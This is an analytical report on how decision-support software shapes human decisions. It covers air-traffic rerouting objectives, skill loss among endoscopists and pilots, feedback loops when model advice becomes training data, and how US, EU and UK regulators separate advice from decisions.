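The first acceptance figure comes from Atlanta. Delta told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that FAA facilities in the area had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, or 86 percent, and that 29 of its flights took reroutes around weather there on 4 November. The eight rejections are mildly reassuring because they show that local managers sometimes decline a recommendation. But these managers see only what two other offices have already let through, so the figure doesn't measure how good the software's raw suggestions are. Like any agreement rate, it also doesn't measure how much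 the recommendations influenced the managers' decisions.

### How the objective ranks the options

Suppose a storm blocks a route and the software finds three workable reroutings.

- **A** delays one flight by 40 minutes and four flights by 5 minutes each.
- **B** delays three flights by 20 minutes and three by 5.
- **C** delays ten flights by 10 minutes each.

The objective combines the total delay with the worst delay to any single flight:

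cost = w × total delay + (1 − w) × worst delay

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that someone has to choose. The lowest cost ranks first.

| Rerouting | Total delay | Worst delay | Cost at w = 0.8 | Cost at w = 0.5 | Cost at w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 min | 40 min | **56** | 50 | 44 |
| B | 75 min | 20 min | 64 | **47.5** | 31 |
| C | 100 min | 10 min | 82 | 55 | **28** |

Each rerouting ranks first in one of the three cost columns, although the weather, flights and forecasts are the same in all three. A ranks first when w is above 0.57, B when it is between 0.29 and 0.57, and C when it is below 0.29. A manager who accepts the top suggestion is also accepting someone's judgment of how much it matters to spare one planeload of passengers a long wait.

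A short list makes this harder to see. If the screen shows two options and w is 0.8, the manager chooses between A and B. She may well overrule the software's first choice and pick B without learning that under another plan nobody would have waited more than ten minutes.

Designers make many other choices when they set an objective. Counting delay per flight gives a 50-seat aircraft the same weight as a 180-seat one, so a tool that counts it per passenger instead will tend to hold the smaller aircraft. If the objective ignores delays from previous days, the tool could hold the same early-evening flight from the same small city every time there is a storm, and a manager who works one shift in three might not notice.

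The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* gives the goal as zero delays at the start of the day, with flights that leave on time, arrive on time and follow the most efficient paths. These aims can conflict. Holding an aircraft at the gate for 15 minutes makes its departure late but may save fuel by sparing it from circling at its destination. The fact sheet gives no weights for settling such conflicts, and a local manager would need them to know what she is being asked to approve.

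Time-based metering, an older scheduling system, shows how a rule can determine who waits without anyone intending it. The system gives arriving flights a place in the queue for a busy airport. In slides in the FAA's *2018 August 15 SWIFT 4 Meeting Presentation* (2018), Delta said that metering had put disproportionate delay on "close in" cities. The likely reason is that flights from far away are already in the air and have their places by the time one is requested for a short flight. Delta found that requesting a place earlier reduced the delay, and one idea was to trigger the request when boarding passes are scanned at the gate.

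### Advice that looks like one's own

Traffic managers may accept a recommended route because it is good, or because it is the kind they would have chosen. Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst tested the second possibility with 16 air traffic controllers in a simulator. The controllers first resolved conflicts between aircraft without advice. Later they saw the same traffic in disguised form, along with a replay of either their own earlier solution or a colleague's different one, which they were told came from software. They accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues' and responded to them faster, but they also rejected some of their own.

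The sample is small, and the task was separating aircraft rather than planning traffic hours ahead. But the result is awkward for anyone who judges a tool by its acceptance rate. A developer could raise that rate by training the software to imitate the staff, and it would then mostly tell them what they already thought. The most valuable suggestions are the ones that staff would not have found, and those may be the ones they trust least. (The rejected replays also suggest that controllers are not entirely consistent, so some disagreement with any tool is just noise.)

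Reporting acceptance rates separately for familiar and unfamiliar routes would help in evaluating a tool such as SMART. An 86 percent acceptance rate would mean something different if almost all the accepted routes were standard detours than if they included routes nobody had used before.

### Railways and traffic lights

Train dispatchers have fewer options than air traffic managers, because trains can pass each other only where there is a second track. Norfolk Southern, an American freight railway, uses a program called Movement Planner to work out where its trains should meet and pass.

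Suppose a freight train and a passenger train are approaching each other on a single track with one passing place. Holding the freight train would delay it by 12 minutes, and holding the passenger train would delay it by 8. A program that minimises total delay will hold the passenger train. If the program weights passenger delay more than one and a half times as heavily as freight delay, it will hold the freight train instead.

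In this case US law settles part of the weighting by giving trains run by Amtrak, the national passenger railway, preference over freight. The Justice Department sued Norfolk Southern in 2024, alleging that it had delayed Amtrak's trains to favor its own freight. The suit concerned the company's dispatching in general, not this program. Still, a regulator checking compliance could learn a lot from the weights in the software, which might be easier to inspect than thousands of decisions by dispatchers.

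Traffic lights are usually controlled without a person approving each change. Surtrac, a system from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, detects approaching vehicles and continually replans how long each light should stay green. Each junction also sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic heading their way. The developers tested it at nine junctions in 2012 and reported that journeys took about a quarter less time than under the previous signal timings, with about 40 percent less waiting. These gains are large, but the test covered a small area and the results come from the system's own developers.

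Nobody could approve such plans one at a time, so traffic engineers set limits in advance, such as the shortest and longest time a light may stay green. Without them, a system that minimized only total waiting time would keep a lone driver on a side street waiting for a long time, because stopping 20 cars on a main road for 10 seconds adds as much waiting as holding that driver for 200 seconds. If the system's sensors counted only vehicles, the total would also leave out the time pedestrians spend waiting to cross.

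### When the tool fails and there is no slack

The systems around SMART sometimes break down. On the day SMART launched, a construction crew cut a fibre line in New Jersey, and the FAA paused flights across the Northeast, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. In November, a communications outage led to a nationwide ground stop. The transportation secretary denied that SMART had caused it, according to Nelson's *The FAA Expanded Its AI Air Traffic Tool to All 22 Centers*.

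If SMART itself failed, controllers could still keep aircraft apart, and traffic managers could fall back on older measures such as miles-in-trail and ground stops. These are crude but need little computing. They work best on flights that haven't taken off, because aircraft already in the air must slow down, circle or land elsewhere.

How well this works depends on how full the schedule was. Say an airport can land 40 aircraft an hour, and a storm that nobody forecast cuts this to 30 for two hours. The backlog is

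backlog = (planned arrivals per hour − reduced capacity) × hours of disruption

and once the storm has passed,

time to clear it = backlog / (normal capacity − planned arrivals per hour).

| Planned arrivals per hour | Backlog after two hours | Time to clear it | Total waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 8 aircraft | 1 hour 20 minutes | about 13 aircraft-hours |
| 38 | 16 aircraft | 8 hours | 80 aircraft-hours |

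Planning four more arrivals an hour doubles the backlog but multiplies the total waiting time by six, because the airport has so little spare capacity to clear it. Staff can shorten the recovery by cancelling flights or holding them on the ground elsewhere, but the airport still cannot land more than 40 aircraft an hour.

Better forecasts could justify a fuller schedule by making surprises rarer. The FAA's fact sheet lists room for new airlines, cargo operators and air taxis among SMART's benefits. If this new traffic takes up all the capacity the tool finds, ordinary days will run more smoothly, but days when the forecast fails will be worse than before. Staff will also have had less practice at planning by hand (see the next section).

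AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* reports that lawmakers asked in an October letter how SMART would perform in severe weather or during equipment outages. The FAA's November announcement did not address their questions about safety testing and training, Pope reports. A complete outage would be obvious, but if one of the 200 data streams stopped updating without warning, the tool might keep producing plausible routes around a storm that had already moved. Managers would be more likely to catch this if the screen showed the age of each forecast beside the route that depends on it. They could also plan for 34 arrivals instead of 38 when the weather is uncertain, but someone senior would have to accept the extra delay on days when nothing goes wrong.

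## What long use does to skills and to the data

A traffic manager who has accepted the reroutes her software suggests for five years may struggle to plan one by hand when the software fails. She may also struggle to spot a bad suggestion, since that takes much the same skill. Meanwhile, the records fill up with decisions that the software influenced, and engineers would use those same records to look for its mistakes. Both problems build slowly, so a short trial is unlikely to reveal them.

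### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines deskilling as a decline in clinicians' existing skills that occurs because automation leaves them less independent practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can draw a box around suspicious growths on the screen. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

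In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations with the software in place. The 19 endoscopists had almost 28 years of experience on average.

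| | Before, without AI | After, without AI | After, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

The endoscopists' adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), meaning they found adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000. Even with AI, they found adenomas less often than they once had without it, though that difference could be due to chance.

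There are several other possible explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the endoscopists may have been rushed or tired. An endoscopist who hurries will find fewer adenomas without having lost any skill. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill, rather than change a habit, in three months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study lacks withdrawal times, which show how long an endoscopist spent inspecting the bowel.

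The patients also changed. More of them were men, which should have raised the rate, but they were slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come.

Much of the decline also came from a few doctors. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the rate for the 14 men fell only from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest. This could be regression to the mean, in which a few unusually good months are followed by ordinary ones.

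*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports another objection, that the study's secondary outcomes did not significantly decline. This objection is only partly convincing, because the average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of a fifth, about the same proportion as the fall in the main measure. But the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed level, so if the endoscopists were missing more growths, they were probably missing the less dangerous ones.

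### Later studies that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before the period, 26.7 percent with AI and 27.2 percent afterwards. This shows no clear decline, although the confidence interval includes a fall to roughly 23 percent.

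The two studies measured different things. The Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using AI by the last phase, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies) suggest that the Polish effect may fade once endoscopists stop using the software. An endoscopist who is used to waiting for the software to draw a box may search less carefully on a day without it, then recover the habit of searching carefully.

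A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), makes even that less certain. It covered three years at a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the other rooms did not decline, and the stronger endoscopists improved, though experience gained over the three years could have hidden some loss of skill. A letter in response, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that endoscopists found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI, and suggests that the software distracts them with trivial growths. But a cancer is harder to overlook than a tiny growth, so the patients in the two groups may have differed even though the researchers matched them.

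Lasting deskilling among experienced endoscopists remains unproven. Budzyń and colleagues also suggested that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in their control groups have become worse at working without it. That can't easily explain the result of a study described in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, which used separate control sites and found 22 percent higher odds of adenoma detection where AI was available.

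### Pilots, and whether a lost skill matters

Aviation researchers have studied this problem for longer. In *Flying the needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found that long-haul pilots, who land less often, flew a simulated approach by hand less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice mattered more than total experience. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots and found their control of the aircraft mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually does for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. If that holds elsewhere, a loan officer who has spent years confirming recommendations may still know how to read a payslip but be slower to notice inconsistencies in a file.

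Some lost skills don't matter. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon, once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He says in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) that surgeons can now handle many of those complications without opening it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call such changes "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study. Doctors practise one part of a task less and give more attention to others. They think this becomes unsafe if institutions fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the software is absent or wrong.

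The gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad makes a similar distinction in Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*. Medical AI needs long-term human supervision because its performance can change as the world around it changes. A surgeon can tell whether keyhole instruments are working without being good at open surgery, but an endoscopist who can't find adenomas unaided has no way to tell that the software has started to miss them.

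### Skills that never form

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, warns that trainees who learn only with AI may never become able to recognise its errors, though it found no direct evidence of deskilling in that profession. A hospital could easily overlook this gap in trainees' skills because their unaided performance was never higher, so there would be no decline to notice. To detect the gap, the hospital would have to compare them with people who trained without AI.

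Such comparisons are scarce, and the results in colonoscopy are fairly reassuring. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later performance among endoscopists who trained with AI, but it covered only six people. In the Norwegian trial, the seven less experienced endoscopists improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI. They scored 36.3 percent after it was withdrawn, but the three with the lowest starting rates did few examinations in that phase, which raised the average. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the endoscopists, almost none of that gain over the starting rate remained. The software helped them while they used it but had no clear lasting effect on their skills, good or bad.

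*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports worse results from an experiment outside medicine. People who solved 12 maths problems with AI and then continued without it solved fewer of the remaining problems, and skipped more, than people who had worked alone throughout. The participants were not professionals in training, and a single session is weak evidence about the effects of years of practice. Still, a habit of giving up early would be a serious problem in someone whose job is to question a machine's recommendations.

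### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even a skilled loan officer needs to know where the model tends to be wrong. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 5 percent of one group of applicants will default and 30 percent of another, so the bank approves the first group and refuses the second.

| | Model predicts | Truth | Bank observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 approved | 40 defaults | 40 defaults | 40 defaults |
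| 200 refused | 60 defaults | 20 defaults, had they received loans | Nothing |

Only 10 percent of the refused applicants would have defaulted, well below the bank's 20 percent threshold, and the bank has turned away 180 people who would have repaid. The model still looks perfectly calibrated, and the bank's records would be the same if the model had been right about the refused applicants.

Retraining on repaid and defaulted loans doesn't solve this, because the refused applicants aren't in the data. If the bank refused everyone with two missed payments, the new model would have to estimate their risk from borrowers with fewer. Defaults show the bank when its model is too lenient, but it has no similar evidence when the model is too strict, so repeated corrections may make the model more and more cautious.

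In a hospital, treatment can prevent the outcome that an alert predicts. Suppose 40 of 100 patients flagged for sepsis would develop it without treatment, and early treatment prevents 30 of those cases. The records then show sepsis in only 10 patients, which makes the alert look inaccurate even though it was useful. A model retrained on those records would rate such patients as fairly low risk.

The hospital can also overcount correct alerts. Suppose it instead counts anyone who receives antibiotics and a blood test for infection as a sepsis case. If the alert prompts doctors to order both for the 40 patients at risk and for 30 others who have no infection, 70 of the 100 alerts will look correct. The same alert therefore scores 10 or 70 percent depending on how the hospital counts cases, when the correct figure is 40 percent.

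### When the model's advice returns as evidence

When outcomes are missing or slow to arrive, developers often train models on staff decisions instead. Imagine 100 similar loan applications, of which experienced officers working alone would refuse 40. A model recommends refusing all 100, and the officers refuse 80. A new model trained on these decisions learns an 80 percent refusal rate, although half of those refusals happened only because of the old model. The bank might even cite the officers' 80 percent agreement with the old model as proof that it was good.

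The effect can grow with each round of retraining. The four rehabilitation patients in the insurance example need 12, 16, 22 and 30 days of care. An imaginary insurer forecasts the average stay, stops paying on that day, and uses the recorded stays to forecast the average for the next four patients, who have the same needs.

| Round | Forecast | Recorded stays | Average error against records | Average error against need |
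|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 days | 12, 16, 20, 20 | 3 days | 6 days |
| 2 | 17 days | 12, 16, 17, 17 | 1.5 days | 6 days |
| 3 | 15.5 days | 12, 15.5, 15.5, 15.5 | 0.9 days | 6.3 days |

By the third round, the insurer is ending three of the four stays early. Its forecasts now seem much more accurate, but only because the patients leave on the predicted day. A reviewer who checks a request for more days against recent stays will find that hardly any patients seem to need the extra days.

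### Random approval

A bank can learn whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid by lending to a few of them. Suppose it would normally refuse 10,000 people a year but approves 200 of them at random. It earns 1,000 on each loan that is repaid and loses 4,000 on each default, the ratio implied by its 20 percent threshold.

| True default rate among the 10,000 | Defaults among the 200 | Bank's result on the 200 | Result if it had approved all 10,000 |
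|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 60 | Loses 100,000 | Loses 5 million |
| 10 percent | 20 | Gains 100,000 | Gains 5 million |

Chance might change either number of defaults by about a dozen, too few to confuse the two cases. The bank therefore risks about 100,000 to find out whether it is forgoing 5 million a year.

But the borrowers share the risk. If the model was right, 60 people end up with debts they can't repay and damaged credit records. The bank could make the loans smaller, but then it would learn mostly about small loans. It could also choose more people from just above the threshold, as long as it records each person's chance of selection and weights the results by it. Either way, it may have to wait 18 to 24 months for an answer, and two applicants with identical files may get different decisions by random selection.

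A hospital can't randomly leave flagged patients untreated if it knows that treatment helps them, but an insurer can pay for a random share of the requests it would otherwise refuse. This helps patients whose requests were reasonable, and it gives the insurer some records of stays that its own forecast did not cut short.

### Withholding advice, and recording the first answer

Organisations can also hide the advice in a random share of cases. This shows how far it changes decisions, provides decisions for retraining that it did not directly influence, and gives staff some practice. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose using regular tests without AI to track

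drift = (later unaided performance − earlier unaided performance) / time between them.

For the Polish endoscopists, that would be roughly −2 percentage points a month over three months. Di Santi and Florida tested their measures only in a simulation, but this one is simple enough to use anywhere that records results.

Withholding advice can lead to worse decisions in the cases that go without it. Going by the Norwegian trainees' rates, if the software were switched off for one patient in ten, about 8 fewer patients in every 1,000 would have a polyp detected. The experienced endoscopists gained nothing from the software, so switching it off would not lower their detection rate. Unaided decisions also become a worse benchmark if staff have already lost skill or stopped looking carefully, so an organisation should measure staff performance before it introduces the tool.

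The other remedy is to ask for the person's own answer before showing the advice, and to store both with the final decision. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) combines this with withholding some advice in an experiment on financial decisions. Participants make a choice, see either advice or the message "No advice available", and then confirm or change their choice. A bank that kept such records could train its next model on the first answers instead of on decisions its last model had influenced.

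Asking staff for a first answer before they see the model's advice takes time. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, which pools studies of lung scans, radiologists who read each scan before seeing the software's marks took about 78 seconds longer per case than without the software, although the difference was not statistically significant. At 50 scans a day, that would add 65 minutes. Busy staff may enter a careless first answer because they know the advice is coming, and careful staff may become attached to their answer and reject good advice. Asking for a first answer in only a random tenth of cases would reduce the extra time to about six and a half minutes a day and still give the developers some judgements that the model had not influenced.

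## Where law and regulators place the line between advice and decision

Regulators rarely have the evidence available to a bank that records its officers' first answers and can measure how much a score changes their decisions. They often have to classify software before anyone has used it, or judge one refusal long after it happened, so they rely on facts that are easier to establish. American medical regulators look at what the software lets a clinician check. The EU's AI Act starts with the software's purpose, British data law with what the person did, and European aviation guidance with which tasks the software takes over. The same system can therefore count as advice under one test and as a regulated decision under another.

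### Medical software in the United States: can the clinician check it?

In American law, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, and its maker may have to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective before selling it. A 2016 statute exempts some software that advises clinicians. To qualify, the software must meet all of four criteria:

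1. It is not meant to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory test or a sensor.
2. It is meant to display, analyse or print medical information.
3. It is meant to support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is meant to let that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them.

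The first criterion alone decides many cases. Under it, software that reads mammograms, such as Transpara, is a device in the United States however carefully a radiologist reviews its marks. The fourth criterion separates advice from decision. A recommendation counts as advice if the clinician can retrace how the software reached it and make up her own mind.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is nonbinding guidance, explains how the agency applies the criteria. For the fourth criterion, the FDA wants the clinician to see which patient data the software used, what data was missing, and how the developers built and tested the software. One example of exempt software lists treatment options for kidney failure, names the clinical guidelines behind them, and shows how the patient fits each option.

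In an example on the other side of the line, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the written report and the patient's record. The maker discloses that it trained the software on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but not which facts in the record the software uses, how breast density or ethnicity varied among those cases, or what drove a particular suggestion. The FDA treats this software as a device, even though the clinician does not need to decide urgently.

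These disclosures are sensible, but the test establishes only that the clinician could check the advice. The software's legal status stays the same even if she never opens the clinical studies. If a model has hundreds of inputs, she may be able to judge from a description of the training data whether it suits her patients in general, but still have no way to tell when it is wrong about a particular patient.

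Until January 2026, the FDA also expected exempt software to offer a list of options. It now tolerates a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. For example, software may suggest one antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The law firm Covington points out that the FDA has not changed its reading of the statute, under which a specific output still fails the third criterion. The agency has said only that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software, so makers are relying on a policy that the FDA could change.

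The old rule probably did little for doctors' independence. A list of three drugs gives a doctor no more freedom than a list of one if no competent doctor would choose the other two. But Covington also notes that the FDA has not defined when only one option is "clinically appropriate", so the developer will usually have to make that judgement, long before the doctor meets the patient.

### Urgent advice, and the evidence for treating it differently

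The FDA says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is "unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis of the advice. Its list of devices includes software that analyses a patient's medical information to detect sepsis and raises an alert.

The FDA's treatment of prediction software can depend on how soon the predicted event would occur. The agency may not enforce its requirements for software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA treats it as a device that needs oversight, even though the inputs and the screen could be identical.

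The agency has not said where between 24 hours and several years the line falls. It also measures urgency by the patient's condition, not by the clinician's workload. A doctor with ten-minute appointments may have no more time to examine a ten-year risk score than a nurse has to examine a sepsis alert, but under the guidance the doctor's software can still count as advice.

The FDA also gives a psychological reason: automation bias increases when people must act urgently. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, by Cooley, a law firm that advises companies on these rules, objects that physicians make urgent decisions all the time. It adds that the FDA supports its concern with a single 2004 article, published by an aerospace institute before smartphones were common.

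The complaint about the footnote is fair, but the article's age matters less than Cooley suggests. Much newer evidence shows that doctors can over-rely on software, including the trial in which physicians in Pakistan did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors. Evidence that urgency makes over-reliance worse is harder to find. In the tumour-cell study, for example, a countdown did not make pathologists abandon right answers more often.

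The FDA's case for classifying urgent software as a device doesn't really depend on automation bias, because even a doctor without that bias lacks the time to retrace a recommendation. Without banning the software, the classification lets someone outside the company examine the advice before the emergency, much as aviation authorities did with TCAS.

### Utah: renewing a prescription with no clinician

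The American exemption covers software that advises a professional, but under a pilot that Utah began in January 2026, software can act without one. The state agreed to relax its own rules so that software from a company called Doctronic could renew prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions. At launch the pilot covered about 190 common drugs and excluded controlled ones such as opioids. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before they took effect, after which the software could issue renewals in that class by itself.

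In lending terms, this is an automatic approval, and the doctors test the system instead of reviewing individual patients. That is more honest than asking a doctor to sign 50 renewals in ten seconds. But 250 cases is a fairly small test. Even if the doctors found no errors in them, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence), or 120 wrong renewals in every 10,000. How serious that is depends on whether a wrong renewal means a needless month of a harmless drug or a dangerous interaction.

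A state can waive its own rules about who may prescribe, but not federal law on medical devices. The FDA's exemption for advice to professionals would not cover software that renews prescriptions on its own, because nobody reviews the basis of the recommendation. According to Covington, the January guidance does not address AI-generated renewals.

### The EU AI Act: what is the software for?

The AI Act imposes heavier duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including a duty to make human oversight possible, which the next section covers. Most of these duties fall on the provider, which develops or markets the system, and some fall on the deployer, which uses it. A system can be high-risk because its purpose is on a fixed list, which includes judging whether a person is creditworthy.

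Article 6(3) provides a way out. A system with a listed purpose can escape the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). To qualify, it must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
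- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

Under the preamble to the Act, a system has no material influence on a decision if it has no impact on the decision's substance, and so none on its outcome. This comes close to requiring that advice have no influence at all, but nobody has to measure that influence. The provider assesses its own system, mainly by the kind of task it was built to do.

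In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission reads these exceptions narrowly. If an official assessing a claim for public benefits uses software to look up the relevant law and internal guidelines, the Commission would accept that as preparation, because the software does not evaluate the claim. But if the software is meant to produce "a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case", the Commission considers its role decisive. Even labelling documents as "useful" or "less useful" goes beyond a narrow procedural task. The FDA's new leniency is nearly the opposite, since software can name a single drug and still escape the device rules in practice.

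The Commission also rejects the defence that insurers and banks use most often, which is that a person takes part in the decision. A person's involvement doesn't change the software's purpose, and a provider can't escape the high-risk class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The person's role matters only as evidence that the software's task is procedural or preparatory.

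For a credit score, none of this needs arguing. The exceptions are never available to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as their finances, health or reliability. Scoring a loan applicant does exactly that. A bank could show that its officers ignored the score in every case, and the system would still be high-risk. (The Commission also includes scores that a credit agency sells to lenders, which fits the SCHUFA ruling.)

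### Systems in several parts

If several programs together produce an output that materially influences a decision about a person, the European Commission treats them as one high-risk system. A provider therefore could not avoid the rules by having one program read an applicant's payslips, a second grade her spending and a third combine the two, then describing each as a small preparatory step. The same applies to AI agents that coordinate their actions. A part can stay exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed or structure the output that influences the case.

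The draft does not apply that principle evenly. Fraud-detection software stays outside the credit category even if a bank uses its output to assess creditworthiness. So does a model for calculating the bank's capital reserves, even when its result goes into a separate credit-scoring system. The Act exempts fraud detection, so the Commission had limited discretion over that exclusion. Still, if a mistaken fraud flag lowered an applicant's credit score, the rules would cover the score but not the flag.

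A company that sells a general-purpose language model can't avoid the high-risk class by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its advertising or examples promote them. The European Commission also warns that a firm can take on a provider's duties by changing a system's purpose. A bank that buys an ordinary chatbot for writing and then has it recommend loan refusals may therefore become the provider of a high-risk system.

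### Which systems the EU rules cover, and from when

| System | High-risk? | From |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score for a person | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Credit score for a company, even if its owner backs the loan | No | |
| Detecting financial fraud | No | |
| Risk assessment and pricing for life or health insurance | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Checking claims under a health policy | Not under the insurance category | |
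| Sorting emergency calls or emergency patients | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that is a medical device and needs outside assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component in managing road traffic | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a car or aircraft | Mostly left to the industry's own safety laws | |

The European Commission reasons that deciding whether a health insurance claim is valid, or how much to pay, differs from assessing a customer's risk or setting a price. Software an insurer uses to decide who gets a policy is therefore high-risk, but software used to decide when to stop paying for a policyholder's rehabilitation might not be. Prior authorisation is harder to classify because it comes before treatment but under an existing policy. A public insurer might also fall under a separate category for public benefits. Still, a European dispute like the one over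 nH Predict could fall largely outside the high-risk rules, although data protection law would apply.

A fixed list such as Cigna's PxDx might not come under the Act, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate its output, and software that only compares two billing codes infers very little. Such software can still have an influence close to 1, so some of the systems whose output most fully determines the decision may be too simple for the Act to cover.

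Medical software is high-risk under a different rule if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess, and the exceptions in Article 6(3) do not apply to it. Much software that supplies information for diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment in Europe, so a sepsis alert would probably be high-risk even if a nurse reviewed it.

In transport, the line depends on whether a system is a safety component. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission’s New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that, for regulated products, safety components can include systems whose failure would endanger people, even if their makers intended something else. The Commission gives lane assistance in cars as an example and excludes functions that only improve efficiency, as long as a mistake could not hurt anyone. The Act leaves most requirements for cars and aircraft to the laws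 that already govern them, which must take its high-risk requirements into account. Its list of infrastructure uses includes road traffic but not air traffic, so aviation regulators would mostly be responsible for a European tool like SMART.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed the original dates to those in the table. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, lists the new dates and attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. The amendment is separate from the proposal to rewrite the GDPR's rule on automated decisions.

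The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* says the guidelines have yet to be formally adopted. It gives 23 July 2026 as the closing date for the consultation, while Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives 23 June. Even a final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

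Older systems may also remain outside the rules for years, because those already on the market are covered only if their design later changes significantly. The terms are stricter for public authorities. The draft gives the cutoff as 2 August 2026 in one passage and as the date when the high-risk rules start to apply in another. This inconsistency would matter to a bank that introduced a credit score in early 2027.

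The weakness of this test is that it imposes the same duties on a bank whether its officers barely consult a score or let it settle every application. But it also stops the bank from avoiding those duties by having someone sign off on the decision, and after the American insurance cases, that seems to justify some unnecessary paperwork.

### The UK: did a person take a meaningful part?

Since February 2026, the UK's version of the GDPR has treated a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". If the decision also has a legal or similarly significant effect, the organisation must tell the individual about it and let them give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

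The new rules allow most such decisions if these safeguards are in place, whereas the EU's court found a prohibition in the original GDPR. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The test of meaningful human involvement therefore mostly determines whether a refused borrower gets these particular protections, and less often whether the bank may automate at all.

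The statute does not define "meaningful". It requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far they relied on profiling to reach the decision. Ministers can also decide by regulation whether particular arrangements count as meaningful.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, has published draft guidance on the new rules. Its older guidance on AI and data protection gives a practical idea of what involvement requires. Reviewers should actively check a recommendation rather than routinely apply it. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and should weigh it alongside all the available data and other relevant factors.

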